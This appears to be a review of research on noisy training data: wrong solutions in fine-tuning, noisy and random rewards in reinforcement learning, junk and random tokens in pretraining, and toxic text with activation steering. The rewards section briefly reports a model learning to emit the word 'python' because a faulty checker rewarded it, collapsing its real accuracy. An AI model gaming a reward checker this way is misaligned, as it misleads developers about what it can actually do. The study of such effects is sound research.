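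To test this, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter model, which did better with the paraphrases than with any other training set. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals. Their perplexity (a measure of how surprising text is to a model) was 3.87, compared with 4.00 for the originals, so some of the gain may have come from clearer explanations rather than a familiar style.

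A wrong final answer is also a poor measure of how much of a solution is wrong. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. A dataset in which every final answer is wrong can therefore still consist mostly of correct steps. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated errors in their training data but few that spoil every later step.

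When the same model wrote all the solutions, training on those with right answers usually gave better results. The difference was clearest on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Across three small models, accuracy was 34% to 38% after training on solutions with right answers and 16% to 21% after training on solutions with wrong ones. The results support using imperfect model-written solutions when the alternative is text in an unfamiliar style, but they don't support adding errors to good solutions.

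### Rewards from an answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. The standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if not. The program then computes each attempt's advantage:

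advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If two of eight attempts match the key, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The matching attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

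If a wrong answer in the answer key matches some of the model's attempts, training reinforces the faulty reasoning behind them. If it matches none, the problem is wasted. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of error active and the second inactive.

Even inactive errors lowered accuracy when data was scarce. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems after replacing some answers with inactive errors, strings the model was unlikely to produce. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the answers replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%.

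Yang and colleagues also tracked the model's progress on the mislabelled problems. At first, its most common answer became correct about as fast on these as on the others, presumably because the reasoning it learned from correctly labelled problems carried over. Later in training, it did worse on the mislabelled problems than on the others, much as a classifier does when it starts to memorise wrong labels.

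### Random and wrong rewards that seemed to work

In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning could work even with extremely bad rewards. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Shao and colleagues also reported that training with an answer key made entirely of wrong answers brought the model within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

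Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. Their model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped, according to the same survey.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from what the model could already do. It may have memorised the test problems, which is how *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and related work explain the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random or wrong rewards gave at best marginal and unstable gains.

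Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to clipping, a limit on how far an update can change the probability of an attempt. Random rewards favour no attempt on average, but clipped updates can still change how varied a model's answers are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a different model received random rewards for its responses to meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Random rewards can apparently reinforce whatever useful behaviour a prompt already brings out.

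Random rewards improved on no training in the most favourable reports, but by less than correct rewards did. Noise would be beneficial only if some mixture of correct and incorrect rewards beat correct rewards alone.

### The "100% wrong" dataset

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the answer key that was supposed to be entirely wrong. Shao and colleagues had built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 randomly chosen answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise a right answer written in a different format.

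To clean the dataset, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong answers using a program and a GPT-5 judge, and removed the matches. This excluded 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4% were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time, so the true share may have been higher. But they found no errors when they checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

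The excluded problems, about 2,500 of them, are plenty to learn from. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model on eight problems with correct answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 30 points.

After the cleaning, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, by 1.5% at 10% wrong answers and by 9.8% at 100%. The model trained only on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which the tests require. So the model may have learned the format from the wrong answers, but apparently no mathematics.

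The loss at 10% is small enough to be partly chance, particularly on the AIME math competition, where two years of exams contain only 60 questions. The overall decline is much firmer evidence and shows no sign of an interior optimum, although a peak below 10% remains possible.

The wrong answers were easy for the model to learn because it had generated them itself. During training, it earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong answers than from the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Its solutions also became shorter, falling on AIME problems from an average of 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 with only wrong answers.

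Random answers, such as arbitrary whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Attempts would rarely match these answers, but they may have done this damage because GRPO gives rare matches a great deal of weight. If one of 16 attempts matches by accident, its advantage is +3.9. The result doesn't directly contradict Shao and colleagues' finding for random rewards, because these rewards depended on a fixed key of random answers, not on a coin toss.

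Zhu and Kang then studied real human errors in BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries. They took 600 training examples, found errors in 372 (62%) and corrected them. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% higher accuracy than training on the originals. They tested the models on a benchmark whose errors others had corrected, so errors in the test can't easily explain the gap. This experiment compares only two levels of error, but it is probably the best guide to what cleaning a real dataset would achieve.

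### A theory of noisy rewards

The steady losses seem to conflict with a theory in which noise affects only how fast a model learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, described a checker by two error rates. The false-negative rate is the chance that it rejects a right answer, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. They combined these into one number:

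J = 1 − (false-negative rate) − (false-positive rate)

A checker rewards a right answer with probability 1 minus its false-negative rate, and it rewards a wrong answer with probability equal to its false-positive rate. J is the first probability minus the second. A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then under GRPO with small steps it changes at the rate

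dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero and the model learns. When J is zero, it has no tendency to improve or get worse. When J is negative, right answers earn less than wrong ones on average, and accuracy collapses. Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks.

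The theory predicts that any checker with J above zero eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, provided that the model sometimes answers correctly at the start. Real training, however, may end before that happens. In Gupta and Joshi's Python experiment, the final scores at J = 0.3 were 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The lower score occurred when false positives made up most of the errors, a difference that J alone does not capture.

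The equation also implies that the best noise level is zero. For any given p, the ratio J/σ is largest when the checker makes no errors, because noisy rewards can't correlate with correctness better than correctness itself does.

### Why the theory and the experiments differ

Rad and colleagues assume that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is right. If the checker wrongly rejects one right answer, it will probably accept the next, so this kind of error, called resampled noise, averages out over many attempts. A wrong answer in an answer key is fixed noise, because it makes the checker reject every right answer to that question throughout training.

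Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that 30% of the model's wrong attempts at those questions match the key. Over the whole dataset, the checker rejects about 10% of right answers and accepts about 3% of wrong ones, so J is 0.87, which suggests only slightly slower learning. But on the mislabelled questions, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so J is −0.3. Training pushes the model towards wrong answers on one question in ten, and only what it learns from other questions can counteract this. Zhu and Kang therefore argue that developers can learn little about errors in a real answer key from a model's tolerance of randomly flipped rewards.

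Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than their frequency suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was clean. A model can learn to produce such a trigger during training, which raises the false-positive rate and can turn a positive J negative. An error rate measured only before training would not show this change.

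Fixed errors don't always have large effects, though. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, much as Zhu and Kang did. In most of the seven combinations of model and subject, accuracy stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models maintained their accuracy on mathematics and science with 70% wrong answers, while Llama models got worse at 50%.

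Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since "close" could cover a loss of two or three points. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model was capable of correct reasoning on every problem. They attribute the difference between models mainly to pretraining. The Llama models fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones, often with reasoning that didn't support the answer.

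### Does a little reward noise help?

The best candidate for evidence that errors can help is an experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks, using unit tests (automatic checks of a program's output) to determine the reward. In their main experiment, they decided at random, with a given probability, whether to flip every test result for a group of attempts at a task, and they decided again each time training returned to that task. The table shows the best scores reached on 90 validation tasks during training, with the number of runs in brackets.

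| Groups flipped | Average test score | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% (4) | 81.4% (2) |
| 10% | 89.4% (6) | 84.1% (2) |
| 15% | 89.2% (4) | 81.6% (3) |
| 20% | 89.6% (4) | 82.7% (2) |
| 30% | 88.0% (4) | 81.0% (2) |
| 40% | 81.7% (4) | 75.6% (2) |
| 50% | 59.9% (4) | 55.1% (2) |

The share of programs passing every test was 2.7 percentage points higher with 10% noise than with none, a difference of between two and three of the 90 tasks. That difference comes from two runs at each noise level, and it almost disappears at 15%. The average test score, which was measured over more runs, was slightly lower with noise at every level. Picking the best moment in each run also makes small differences less reliable. Plesner and colleagues say that their results don't establish a benefit from noise.

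They also tried multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.3% with 30% noise. They did one run at each level. The test had 198 questions, so the largest gap, 0.4 points, is less than one question.

The results are better evidence of tolerance, and the form of the noise explains much of it. Flipping a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves their relative sizes unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At 20% noise, the push towards right answers is 60% as strong on average but still points the same way. (At 50% it disappears, and the remaining improvement probably comes from a penalty for badly formatted answers, which the noise left alone.)

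Flipping the results of individual attempts changes how attempts in a group compare, and it appears to do more harm. When Plesner and colleagues tested 10% noise, the best average test score was 86.4% with individual attempts flipped and 85.4% with individual test results flipped. Each figure comes from two runs.

Noise could in principle help a model explore. Plesner and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable optimisation problem in which noisy rewards sometimes moved the search out of a poor region where the noiseless search stayed. Their example used a different kind of noise and is not evidence about performance on new problems.

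Gupta and Joshi's table of 16 studies of training with faulty rewards lists no case in which they improved on clean rewards. The best outcome listed is unchanged accuracy on new problems. In one of these studies, Xu and colleagues corrected cases in which a checker had rejected right answers, and accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%.

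## Random and low-quality text in language-model pretraining

Language models tolerate strings of random tokens surprisingly well. These strings look nothing like ordinary text, whereas a wrong step in a mathematical solution looks much like a right one, so a model can't easily treat it differently. Badly written text, unlike random tokens, still contains some information, and whether it is worth keeping depends mainly on how much higher-quality text is available.

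### Random tokens

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on about 8 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added noise to imitate the gibberish web crawlers collect when they decode a page wrongly, drawing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary but making about 100 of them more common. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the training set and stayed the same through 20 or more passes over the data.

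With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% it rose by about 1%. In a larger model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 steps. Some of this increase occurred because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the noisy ones trained on fewer clean tokens. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text.

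They also used linear probing to test the models' features on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise, 71.3% with 1% noise, 71.1% with 5% and 71.3% with 20%, so the noise had no measurable effect. They warn that noise can lower accuracy on later tasks by 1.5%, but this figure comes from a separate model, which had noise concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary and averaged 69.8%. The loss disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier.

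### Why the loss rises so little

After reading a few random tokens, a model can tell that the rest of the passage will be random too. The best it can then do is to predict each token's overall frequency in the noise, which is easy to learn. If no stretch of noise could ever occur in clean text, the average training loss splits into two parts:

L(mixture) = (1 − α) × L(clean) + α × L(noise)

where α is the corruption fraction. A large enough model can minimise the two parts separately, and its predictions on clean text are then the same as if there had been no noise.

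In a model of limited size, the two parts compete. Let p_c = e^(−L(clean)) and p_n = e^(−L(noise)) for a model trained on clean text, and suppose that giving up a small amount ε of p_c raises p_n by ε/k. Ru and colleagues showed that this trade can lower the loss on the mixture only if

α/(1 − α) > k × p_n/p_c

Random tokens are so hard to predict that k is large, meaning that even if the model got much worse at predicting clean text, it would barely improve on the noise. Below the threshold, the noise doesn't change the best solution. The argument explains the direction of the result better than its size, because k has to be measured on trained models.

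A small increase in loss can take much more training to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to the number of clean tokens raised to the power −0.05. Losing 20% of the clean tokens then raises the loss by only 1.1%, but reversing that increase takes 25% more training.

Some of the harm from noise seems to depend on how training begins. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced up to half of the training sequences with random tokens. They found that a short warm-up on structured artificial sequences lowered the final loss, especially at higher noise levels. In a one-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, a warm-up of 65 million tokens reduced the natural text needed to reach the same loss by 49%. Warming up on unstructured random tokens made little difference.

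### Runs that collapse

Comparisons of final loss don't show whether noise makes training fail altogether. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No clean run diverged, but some noisy runs did, and the share rose with the noise fraction and the number of layers. With only 5% of tokens as noise, a 35-layer model diverged in three of its 20 runs.

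Noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, similar to the noise in the GPT-2 experiment, caused far fewer failures than noise made of just five different tokens. Real web pages do contain noise with a small vocabulary, such as long codes made of digits and letters. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested the deeper models with the most disruptive noise they had found, and they left out a common stabilising technique that normalises part of the attention calculation, so the risk of collapse is probably lower in a well-protected run. Still, for a developer who can afford only one large run, a small chance of collapse could matter far more than a 0.2% rise in loss.

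### Scrambled documents and invented words

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text: documents with scrambled word order and documents of invented words. They measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. Both kinds of junk raised the loss of a model with 15 million parameters, and this increase was smaller in larger models.

Adding scrambled documents eventually lowered the loss of models with 330 million parameters. After about 11 billion tokens of training, models trained with scrambled text had lower loss at every amount tested except the largest, eight times the original text, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. The scrambled documents were new text that the models had not seen in its proper order, so the gain came from information that survived the scrambling. For example, a scrambled sentence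 about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that they are connected. The gain disappeared for the first token of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the document is scrambled.

The invented words carry no such information, yet adding them in an amount equal to 20% of the original text also improved the loss. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the invented words may act as regularisation, or that they happen to resemble real text in their word lengths and spacing. Ru and colleagues similarly found that their noisy models had lower loss than the clean one on text from Wikipedia and arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, but not on text like their training data. These results are the best hints that meaningless text can itself help. However, Ru and colleagues trained only one GPT-2 model of the main size at each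 noise level, so chance could explain the differences, and neither group compared the noise with stronger ordinary regularisation.

### Junk from social media

Popular social-media posts are fluent, so they are harder to separate from good text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested their effect on four finished language models with continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on raw text. They used posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways:

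- By engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement.
- By content, junk posts were sensational, misleading or superficial according to GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements agreed with those of human reviewers 76% of the time.

The researchers mixed junk and control posts in five proportions, keeping the total at about 1.2 million tokens, and then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning so that it would answer questions properly. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B. The reasoning test asks school science questions to be answered step by step, and the retrieval test requires finding information in long passages. Without the extra pretraining, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on retrieval.

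| Junk share | Reasoning (engagement) | Retrieval (engagement) | Reasoning (content) | Retrieval (content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Engagement junk did little harm at 20% of the training data but much more at 50% or above. Content junk did almost no harm until it made up the whole set. The one-point rise in reasoning with 20% content junk is too small to count as a benefit, because chance could easily move the score that far on a test of 1,172 questions. The other models were less sensitive than Llama on some tests. With engagement junk, Qwen3 4B's score fell from 90.3 to 86.4 on reasoning and from 94.1 to 93.3 on retrieval.

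The model's main failure was answering without reasoning. After training on engagement junk alone, about 75% of Llama's wrong answers on the science questions included no reasoning. Short posts may well teach a model to answer briefly, but length is only part of the cause. The gap in reasoning between junk and control was 10.0 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, and 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone.

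Junk caused only part of the decline. The same amount of clean web text lowered Llama's reasoning score from 77.2 to 66.6, about half the drop that pure engagement junk caused. Smaller training steps also reduced the damage. With steps a tenth as large, retrieval fell only from 91.9 with no junk to 87.6 with only junk. The percentages in the table therefore apply to one way of updating a finished model, and they provide little evidence about how much social-media text a developer could include among trillions of tokens in the original pretraining.

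Later training repaired some of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In the best results, the gap with the original model narrowed from 20.0 to 17.3 points on reasoning and from 22.9 to 9 points on retrieval. Further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean text helped less. Limited retraining therefore doesn't fully repair the damage, but the damage may not be permanent, because the repair data was a small general-purpose set and the comparison was with the original model, which even harmless further training would have made worse.

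### Repeating good text or adding worse text

People who filter web text usually score every document and keep the best few per cent. A strict cut-off leaves a small, clean set that the model must train on many times, while a looser one adds new text of lower quality.

Repeating text works well at first, but Muennighoff and colleagues, cited by Mohri and colleagues, found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses the same limit. Its experiments with a billion-parameter model start from 72 billion tokens, so that even strict filtering leaves enough text to avoid more than four passes. They also test a looser cut-off, keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10%.

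The following example uses that pool size with invented values. The best tenth contains 7.2 billion tokens, each worth one unit the first time the model reads it. The next tenth is the same size, but its tokens are worth 0.6 units each. Each further pass over a text is worth 80% of the previous one. The table gives the total value of training, in billions of units.

| Training tokens | Passes over top 10% | Value of top 10% | Passes over top 20% | Value of top 20% |
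|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 billion | 2 | 13.0 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 28.8 billion | 4 | 21.3 | 2 | 20.7 |
| 57.6 billion | 8 | 30.0 | 4 | 34.0 |
| 115.2 billion | 16 | 35.0 | 8 | 47.9 |

The strict cut-off is better for short training, but the loose one is better for long training because a fourth pass over the best text is worth 0.51 units per token, less than a first pass over the worse text. With 28.8 billion training tokens, the developer could do better than either entry in that row by training on the best tenth three times and the next tenth once, which gives 21.9.

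Poor text helps in this example only because the clean text has run out. A poor token is never worth more than a fresh clean one. If the developer had 57.6 billion tokens of the best text, a single pass over them would be worth the full 57.6 billion, far more than anything in that row, and the best share of poor text would be zero. Any benefit from noise acting as regularisation would be a different effect.

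### How the best cut-off changes with compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, demonstrated this trade-off with models that learn to match images with captions. They compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10% whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the filtered set gave 7.5% higher average accuracy across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, when each filtered pair had appeared more than 30 times, the unfiltered pool was better. Intermediate cut-offs ranked from strictest to loosest with the least training, and in the reverse order with the most.

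To predict the best cut-off, they divided the data into groups by quality and described the error after n samples as

y = a × n^b + d

where a and d are positive and b is negative. A more negative b means that the error falls faster, so the data is more useful. Each repetition moves b towards zero:

b after k repetitions = b × (½)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repetitions that halves the data's usefulness. Goyal and colleagues could use the values for each group to estimate how well models trained on mixtures would perform, without training those models. They caution that the switch to unfiltered data may come later in larger pools. Their models learn by comparing pairs, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons.

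Research on language models partly confirms the pattern. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of documents to keep grew with compute, in proportion to C^0.25 in one collection of web text and C^0.14 in another, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten times the compute thus multiplies the best share by about 1.8 in the first and 1.4 in the second. At 10²³ operations, the predicted best shares were 30% and 10%, so a cut-off that suits one collection may be wrong for another, even with the same compute.

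*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) disputes the trend. It reports similar experiments with several model sizes and training lengths, using a classifier to rank documents by quality. After accounting for random variation, it finds no clear relation between compute and the best cut-off, and it suggests that the opposing result came from extrapolation. The two papers also ranked documents differently, so each could be right about its own filter.

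The strongest evidence for loosening the cut-off comes from Mohri and colleagues, who compared unfiltered web text with five filters that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with enough, even though the test text was much cleaner than the training text. For some of the filters, small models trained on unfiltered text never overtook those trained on filtered text.

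The training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grew faster than the pool of text. For a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb, which kept 13%, after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A fifteenfold increase in text thus required about 150 times as much training, since a larger pool also contains more good text to use up. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, so the prediction is very uncertain, but it suggests that filtering will remain worthwhile for some time.

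The result also depends on most low-quality web text being useless rather than false. Mohri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check whether documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. The result might not hold for a collection full of confident errors, because more compute could make the model learn the errors more thoroughly.

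## Toxic text in language-model pretraining

Much toxic text is well written, unlike most of the junk in web crawls. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher text quality than those with low scores. Developers usually filter out toxic text, but Li and colleagues proposed that a model trained on more of it forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which makes toxic output easier to suppress later.

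### What toxicity filtering costs

The idea came from earlier evidence that filtering has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, after removing documents that scored above various toxicity thresholds. The scores came from the Perspective API, an automatic classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. They then measured how much toxic text each model generated and, after fine-tuning, how well it detected toxic text. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

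| Documents removed | Data kept | Detection of toxicity | Generation of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but also produced the worst detector. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents rather than the most toxic, produced the best one. The strictest filter lowered detection accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest set of hate speech, which was designed to mislead classifiers.

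The small losses from mild filtering are less certain. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, although their averages almost agree. But toxicity detection also declined steadily with stricter filtering on the Pile, a second collection of text, so mild filtering probably does cause some loss.

The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the data, so some of the harm may come from having less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the two effects in a small corpus where 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences reduced the models' social bias and slightly lowered their general performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. The performance loss therefore came from having less text rather than from removing toxicity.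 The experiment leaves open whether the same is true of toxicity detection.

### Concepts that share a direction

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving along one direction might make the text more polite. A model needs to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues suggest that rare concepts overlap most. Filtering out toxic text makes toxicity rare in the training data, so its direction may lie close to that of an unrelated concept. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also damages its representation of that concept.

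They measure this with a quantity called entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. We take the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones.

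Three concepts in a plane show what is at stake. If their directions are at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If they are at 0°, 80° and 100°, the first has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the other two have 0.94. Moving an activation one unit along the second direction then also moves it 0.94 units along the third, so it is almost impossible to suppress one of these concepts alone. The first concept gained its clear direction at the expense of the others. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

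√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with four-dimensional activations. The training data came from three artificial processes, each producing sequences of the same four symbols by its own rules. The network therefore had 12 features to represent, and the lower limit on entanglement for that many features is 0.43. The researchers varied how much data one process contributed and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that process was rare, its features were highly entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8.

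This supports the claim that rare features get worse directions. The mechanism could explain why some toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress. But entanglement fell and then levelled off as data was added, so the mechanism doesn't explain why too much toxic text would reverse the benefit.

Work on factual knowledge offers some independent support. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two terms appeared together in the pretraining text, the more closely the model's representation of the relation fitted a simple linear form. This is a correlation, and it may not carry over to toxicity, which is a much vaguer concept than a capital city.

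### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text, from C4, constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to reach toxic shares of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, with two seeds at each level. This raised the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The percentages are approximate, because by these totals the 4chan text at the highest level made up 22% of all tokens and was equal to 28% of the C4 tokens.

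Most of these levels are well above what a developer would normally encounter. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports that 4.14% of the samples in an ordinary pretraining corpus had a toxicity score above 0.5. Li and colleagues chose the 25% level to make sure they went past any optimum, and they advise against using it.

The 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests stayed at 51–52%. On MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The scores form a shallow inverted U, but Li and colleagues reasonably treat them as roughly constant. The base models got better at detecting toxic statements in ToxiGen as the share of toxic text rose.

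The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations to distinguish toxic from harmless statements. They fitted one probe to each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, and tested it on statements not used for fitting. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 25% toxic text than in one trained on clean text, and more of them were highly accurate.

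By their statistical test, this difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the test treats the heads as the sample, so it shows that these two networks differ, not how much two clean networks trained with different seeds would differ. They also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about six toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

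### Steering away from toxicity

Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic with inference-time intervention, a form of steering. This method picks the heads whose activations best reveal toxicity, 30 of them in this case. While the model generates text, it shifts the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction:

new activation = old activation − strength × toxic direction

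The model's parameters don't change. A stronger shift removes more toxicity but does more damage to the text, so they tested three strengths. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API, here on a scale from 0 to 100. To track the damage, they measured the loss on ordinary web text.

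Toxicity on ToxiGen rose in the untreated models as the toxic share of the training data went from 0% to 20%. In the steered models, it fell until the toxic share reached 10% and then rose, but it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The same U-shaped pattern appeared at all three steering strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10% toxic. The second row shows results with a written instruction to avoid toxic content instead of steering.

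| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
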